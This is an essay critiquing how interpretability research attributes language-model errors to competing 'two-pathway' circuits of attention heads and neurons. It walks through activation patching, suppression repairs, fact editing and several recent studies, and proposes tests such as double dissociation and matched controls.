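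Still, the heuristics show how an error can look like a competition between two components when no new component is involved. Suppose three neurons respond to "226 − 68 =" (the answer is 158). The first adds 2.0 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, the second adds 1.5 to numbers ending in 8, and the third adds 0.4 to numbers ending in 6. Then 158 beats 156 by 3.5 to 2.4. If the second neuron responded weakly and added only 0.3, 156 would win by 2.4 to 2.3. The second neuron would then contribute +0.3 to 158's score minus 156's, and the third would contribute −0.4, so the error would look like a sound component outweighed by a faulty one. But the third neuron also added 0.4 when the model was right, and the model erred because the second neuron responded weakly.

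### Several errors under one label

If errors of one kind arise in several ways, an average over them may not describe any of them, just as the average for head L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B hid its opposite effects on places and languages.

Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, report such a mixture in longer reasoning. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to score seven "functional states" such as retrieving knowledge, committing to an answer and checking it, and followed these scores through each response. Responses labelled as full hallucinations fell into five types. A simple predictor recognised early commitment to an answer 99% of the time and checking that fails to overturn a wrong answer 84% of the time, but it recognised responses with fragmented support only 9% of the time and those that lost track of a rule 25% of the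 time.

These results are suggestive at most. The researchers defined the five types in advance and built the predictor from the same definitions, so success on two types is unsurprising. It is also unclear whether the probes track the states they are named after. When prompts targeted one state, that state changed more than any other in 15 to 17% of cases, compared with 14% expected by chance. Ding and colleagues describe their findings as diagnostic associations and do not claim to have located a circuit. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports distinct routes to hallucination. On TruthfulQA, a test that invites models to repeat common misconceptions, it attributes the errors to poor evaluation of misleading content rather than failure to retrieve the facts.

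### Measuring how concentrated the blame is

Whether a few components or many cause an error is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. The first step is to rank the omitted components on one set of errors. The researcher then adds them to the circuit in that order, and at each size k records the error agreement E(k) on errors that played no part in the ranking. The share of the missing errors that the first k additions explain is

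R(k) = [E(k) − E(0)] / [1 − E(0)]

The same calculation for random sets of components, matched for layer and position, gives a baseline. If a few components cause the errors, R(k) rises steeply and then levels off. If the causes are spread widely, R(k) stays close to the baseline until the circuit includes much of the network. The evaluation also has to measure agreement on the model's correct answers, since a circuit that always gave the repeated name would reproduce every indirect-object error. Redundant causes can show no effect when tested one at a time, so the ranking should test some components together, as Zhang and colleagues did with pairs and larger groups.

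Their final extension gives one point on such a curve. With 63 additions, R is 0.71, compared with 0.18 for the median random set and 0.32 for the best random set. The additions are less than 2% of the candidates, so blame in this task is much more concentrated than expected by chance. But 63 nodes are still far more than the few heads listed in most two-pathway accounts.

The result also depends on where in the network one measures. The errors originate in dozens of heads, but at the point where those heads' signals meet, the altered output of four heads reproduced 88% of the recovered errors. A researcher who measured only there would correctly find that the errors pass through a few heads, but would miss what went wrong upstream.

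When the two answers are nearly tied, a few components may decide the outcome even though many contribute, which is a reasonable defense of short lists. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* makes the related point that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it unchanged. If the right answer trails by 0.2, removing any component that contributes −0.3 will reverse the error, so it is fair to call that component decisive.

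But the claim is weaker than it sounds. If twelve components each contribute −0.3, all twelve are decisive in this sense, just as every member of the majority is decisive in a 51 to 49 vote. The one a researcher happens to remove is no more to blame than the other eleven. In another near-tie, different components may be decisive.

Finding that the same few components are decisive for most errors, but not for correct answers with equally small margins, would support a two-pathway explanation. To check this, a researcher would list every component whose removal reverses each error, then count how many components are on each list and how often the same ones recur. Long lists with little overlap would indicate that the errors depend on many components, even if removing a single component could reverse each one.

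## What is shown by repairing an error through suppression

Researchers who propose two-pathway explanations usually support them by repairing the error. They weaken the components that promote the wrong answer, or strengthen those that promote the right one, and the model starts to answer correctly. For example, halving the hallucination components reduced false "yes" answers, scaling the attention of two heads restored the answer "Apple", and strengthening reliable heads made models close their parentheses. Such a repair is expected if the explanation is true, but how strongly it supports the explanation depends on how likely the same repair would be if the explanation were false.

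### How much of a repair follows from the selection

Let m be the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, on a prompt where m is negative. Suppose a researcher multiplies the output a of one component by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. Then

change in m ≈ −ε × (g · a)

where g is the gradient of m with respect to that output. The product g · a is roughly what the component contributes to m. If the researcher chose the component because its contribution is negative, the change must be positive. The calculation does not depend on what the component computes. It might copy the wrong answer, raise the logits of all short words or pass on noise from an earlier layer, and weakening it would still help.

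This guarantee covers only small changes on the prompts used for the selection, and it does not ensure that m will rise above zero. It is weaker when the selection used a corrupted prompt, because the effect of a patch depends on the difference between two activations, while the effect of scaling depends on the activation itself. Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead on the clean prompt and 2.5 on the corrupted one. Noising the component raises the lead by 0.5, so the component looks harmful, but halving it lowers the lead by 1.0. A repair therefore adds some information when it follows contrastive patching, and less when it repeats the operation used for the selection.

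Repairing an error by suppressing a component does not show that the component caused it. In the five-component example, halving A raises the score from −1.2 to +0.3, and doubling B raises it to +0.8. To tell which one caused the error, a researcher has to know what A and B contribute on prompts the model answers correctly. If A also contributes −3.0 on those prompts, but B contributes +4.0 instead of +2.0, the error comes from B's weak contribution, even though halving A repairs it.

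### Localisation and editing

The same problem arose earlier in research on editing facts. A method called ROME replaces a fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP block, which its developers chose using patching with Gaussian noise. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether patching predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how far restoring the MLP outputs around each layer recovered the right answer, then tried to replace the fact by editing different layers.

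In most layers, the patching effect was almost uncorrelated with edit success, and in layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%. One reason may be that average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for patching to explain. But if an edit can overwrite a fact in almost any layer, overwriting it in one layer does not show that the model stores it there.

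Hase and colleagues found that the patching effect was related to edit success only when they made the edit resemble the patching experiment, by training the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success better than the patching effect did.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the argument to attention heads and to a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They started with an existing method that uses probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 heads and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. They then used training to find the most effective change for a given set of heads. With these optimised changes, 16 random heads did about as well as the chosen 16, and both did about as well as training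 that was not restricted to particular heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective as the unrestricted training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Suppression is a cruder tool than a trained vector, which can write new information into a head's output, whereas scaling can only change the strength of what the head already writes. Scaling an arbitrary head is therefore less likely to repair an error, and a repair is stronger evidence about the head. However, Wang and Veitch also give a reason to distrust their own first comparison, because the method had used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to build the vectors, so the vectors were bound to suit the chosen heads. A study that selects components by their push toward the wrong answer and then reduces that push has the same weakness.

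Some later work does find that location matters. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which edits individual neurons, choosing the neurons at random made edits less successful and less likely to carry over to related questions. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who compared whole layers. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods with one another cannot settle such disputes, because it measures only whether the methods agree. It instead fixes where a model will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on that knowledge. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules are a similar reference case for pathways.

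### What a more demanding repair would show

The first safeguard is to compare the chosen heads with other components. Heads drawn from the whole network make a weak control because many of them barely affect the answer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used a closer match. In a very small model, Pythia-14M, it compared removing layer 3 heads that attend to the words that clarify an ambiguous one with removing other heads from the same layer. In a study of errors, the control heads should also push toward the wrong answer as hard as the chosen ones do. If removing the control heads repairs the error equally well, calling the chosen heads a pathway adds nothing beyond their scores.

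A repair should also do little damage to correct answers and unrelated abilities, and it should work on types of prompt and corruption not used in the selection. The guarantee described above doesn't hold on new prompts. But a general bias can also transfer, as the push toward "no" did in the image models, so the other tests are still needed.

The most demanding test is the double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes patients who can speak but not sing, and others with damage elsewhere who can sing but not speak. Together, these findings suggest that separate systems support the two abilities. The first group alone would not suggest this, because singing might be harder and suffer first from any damage.

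*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tests the effects of removing heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy meanings. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads did not affect the model's ability to supply synonyms. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the meaning-copying heads impaired the copying of nonsense tokens, so the two sets may overlap more in that model.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) takes two further precautions in testing whether removing heads and layers one at a time harms comprehension and production differently. The researchers measured the severity of each removal by the KL divergence of the model's predictions, which favours neither ability. They also withdrew one of their statistics after finding that a term common to both scores explained it.

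Error studies are especially prone to that second problem. If the two "abilities" are giving the right answer and giving the wrong answer on the same prompts, they are one measurement with its sign reversed, at least when the model always gives one of the two. Suppressing the two groups then moves this measurement in opposite directions, largely as expected from how the groups were sorted. To test recall and copying separately, a researcher would need prompts that require only one of them, such as a question with no false statement for recall and a nonsense word to repeat for copying.

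### Competing heads in multi-step reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied capital cities in Gemma-2b, propose a two-pathway explanation for errors in long chains of reasoning in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They gave four models of up to 8 billion parameters seven tasks that repeat a simple step many times, such as tracking a coin through 50 events in which a named person either flips it or does not. On each task, most errors were of one or two types. On the coin task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors involved recalling the wrong name.

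The researchers analysed the token at which such an error occurred. For ten correct predictions and ten errors, they set the output of each attention head to zero and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. They called the heads that supported correct predictions "correct processing heads" and those that supported errors "erroneous processing heads". After excluding ten "basic" heads, whose removal destroyed both kinds of prediction, they found almost no overlap between the two lists. In the errors, removing any one of four heads raised the average probability of the right answer by about 0.6.

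Part of this result follows from the selection, which used the same operation as the repair. Every head on the error list was chosen because removing it lowers the wrong answer's probability. But that probability could have gone to a third token. It went to the right answer, which shows that the model had that answer available. The researchers also tried removing the wrong answer's logit and sampling again. This helped only slightly on the coin task and did substantial harm on multiplication and on a coding task, so removing a head does more than block the model's first choice. The comparison somewhat favours removing heads, though, because blocking the first choice changes every token it is applied to, including correct ones that the detector flags by mistake, while removing a head can leave a correct prediction unchanged.

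To compare the heads on the error list with other heads, the researchers removed every head in the network, one at a time. The ten whose removal most helped the right answer were all on the list, but this sweep used the same ten errors that had defined the list. On 100 new errors, they reported the effect of removing a selected head but not of removing a matched alternative. A later random baseline chose among the same eight to ten candidate heads per model, so it tests how well their method picks from the list, not whether removing heads on the list helps more than removing others.

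The repair did little damage to 300 new correct predictions. This is limited evidence that the repair is selective, because the model was much more certain of its correct predictions than of its errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was between 0.000 and 0.035 for correct predictions and between 0.073 and 0.241 for errors. A general disturbance could flip the less certain predictions and leave the more certain ones unchanged. Correct predictions with the same uncertainty as the errors would have made a fairer comparison.

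The study's strongest result is transfer to new tasks. Li and colleagues trained a small model on errors from five tasks to choose which head to remove, and removed it whenever the main model's uncertainty passed a threshold. On the two tasks that the small model had not seen, accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Llama3-8B, however, got every long multiplication wrong with or without the repair, even when the researchers supplied the exact location of each error. Across all seven tasks, average accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.7% to 48.5%, and to about 61% with the locations supplied. The other three models gained 1.6 to 6.4 points, or 5.6 to 11.8 with the locations supplied.

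This is good evidence that the same few heads influence errors in different tasks, but their roles are less fixed than the labels "basic" and "erroneous" suggest. Head 3 in layer 0 and head 11 in layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B are both "basic" on the coin task, where no prediction is preserved without them. Both are also on the model's final list of erroneous heads, and the researchers removed head 11 in layer 3 to repair multiplication errors.

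All eight heads on that list are in layers 0, 1 and 3, where they process the input long before the model writes an answer. Of the top ten heads that write the answer, six were the same for right and wrong predictions, and two that the researchers examined closely carried both answers at once. This pattern looks more like the altered inputs that Zhang and colleagues traced in the indirect-object task than like two separate routes to the output.

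Li and colleagues argue that the correct route is present but suppressed. Their evidence is that, after a repair, 14 of the top 15 correct processing heads (93.3%) matched those for ordinary correct predictions. But if the ten basic heads are among the 15, as their large effects suggest, most of that overlap would occur for any prediction, right or wrong.

The study did not run a double dissociation. Its two lists come from different prompts, and no experiment identified an ability that the erroneous heads support. The researchers suggest that these heads may follow local patterns that lead to shortcuts. If so, removing them should impair some task on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and this would be worth testing.

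### Image against prior knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) extend their work on false statements to pictures of impossible scenes. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, models complete the text with "moon". With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the knowledge-based answer on only 27% of 436 examples, and Gemma3-12B on 24% of 432, although the paper elsewhere gives Gemma's baseline as 18%. The researchers call the knowledge-based answer "factual", but "sun" correctly describes the picture, so higher "factual accuracy" here means that the model relies less on the picture.

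The researchers used logit inspection at the last position to choose the 20 heads that most often favoured the knowledge-based answer and the 20 that most often favoured the answer in the picture. They then multiplied the knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text by 1 + λ and the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ. Raising λ to 3 increased the share of knowledge-based answers to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma3. Reversing the intervention lowered the share to 16% in LLaVA-NeXT.

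At λ = 3, the multiplier on image attention is −2, so the heads subtract twice what they normally add, which goes well beyond suppression. In LLaVA-NeXT, the average rank of the knowledge-based token fell from 3rd to 31st in the vocabulary. It can still beat its rival in the two-answer comparison because the rival fell further, but other words must often have ranked above both. Since the intervention always changed both groups, it does not show what either contributes alone.

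As a control, the researchers applied the same scaling to 100 random heads and saw no substantial change. The random heads outnumbered the chosen ones but were not matched to them in other respects. The chosen heads are concentrated in the last layers, and those favouring the image direct 61% of their attention to it in LLaVA-NeXT, against an average of 22% for all heads. Scaling a head's image attention can have little effect if that attention is already low. Late heads with equally high image attention would have been a better control.

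To check for damage elsewhere, Ortu and colleagues blocked the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image and tested the models on 1,000 POPE questions. Accuracy stayed at 84% in Gemma3 and 87% in LLaVA-NeXT, but fell to 50% when they removed the image altogether. They conclude that these heads act only when knowledge and image conflict.

This result is only one half of a dissociation, and the test was fairly mild. It set the attention to zero (λ = 1) instead of using λ = 3, which produced the strongest steering, and it left the other 20 heads alone. Accuracy could also hide a shift between "yes" and "no" answers, and performance on POPE may withstand more damage because other heads supply the same visual information. The other half would be an intervention that impairs answers to ordinary questions about pictures but leaves the conflict unchanged.

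The study has better evidence about what the picture-favouring heads compute. The researchers selected these heads without using their attention to the image. On 20 images in which the researchers outlined the odd object, the heads gave it a median of 4.4 times as much attention as the background in Gemma3 and about twice as much in LLaVA-NeXT, while random heads attended to both about equally. In LLaVA-NeXT, deleting the 10 to 30% of image patches that the heads attended to most sharply increased the share of knowledge-based answers, but deleting random patches did not. The heads therefore seem to read information about the contradictory object from the image and pass it on.

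No comparable test shows that the other 20 heads retrieve knowledge. They attend more to text than the first group does, but so does the average head. Scaling the last three MLP blocks changed little, although their logit scores favoured knowledge. The evidence supports one identifiable route from the picture to the answer, which competes with a source of prior knowledge that the study has not located.

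The researchers repeated the procedure on pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and steering toward prior knowledge worked again. They reselected the heads for these pictures, so the result supports the method more than it supports the original heads. Thirteen of the 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3 were the same as before, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance.

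An overlap of this size suggests a common mechanism but does not establish one. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) used two storytelling and description tasks to search for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble aphasic speech. The sets for the two tasks had heads in common in seven cases, and in all seven, removing only the shared heads did not produce the effect on either task. The direct test in the image study would be to steer the strawberry prompts with the heads chosen on the wolf prompts.

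### Observations that would separate the explanations

An error could come from real competition between two pathways, from many components that each contribute a little, or from some other fault that the experimental design makes look like competition. The table lists results that would favour each explanation.

| Test | Real rivalry | Effect of the design | Distributed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
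| Change the corrupted prompt or add a third answer | Each group keeps its members and its computation | Members change sides or no longer belong together | Many small contributors appear, and they vary from prompt to prompt |
| Suppress the wrong group and a control set with an equal push toward the wrong answer | The wrong group repairs errors with less damage | Both sets work equally well | Repair improves gradually as the sets grow |
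| Suppress each group on tasks that need only one computation | Each suppression impairs a different task | Both suppressions shift the same bias or impair the same tasks | Both cause small losses on many tasks |
| Run only the two groups on the model's errors | They reproduce most errors, including on new prompts | They reproduce no more errors than control sets do | Error agreement rises slowly as components are added |
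| Apply the whole procedure to a model known to have one mechanism | It finds no second pathway | It still reports two pathways | It finds no second pathway |
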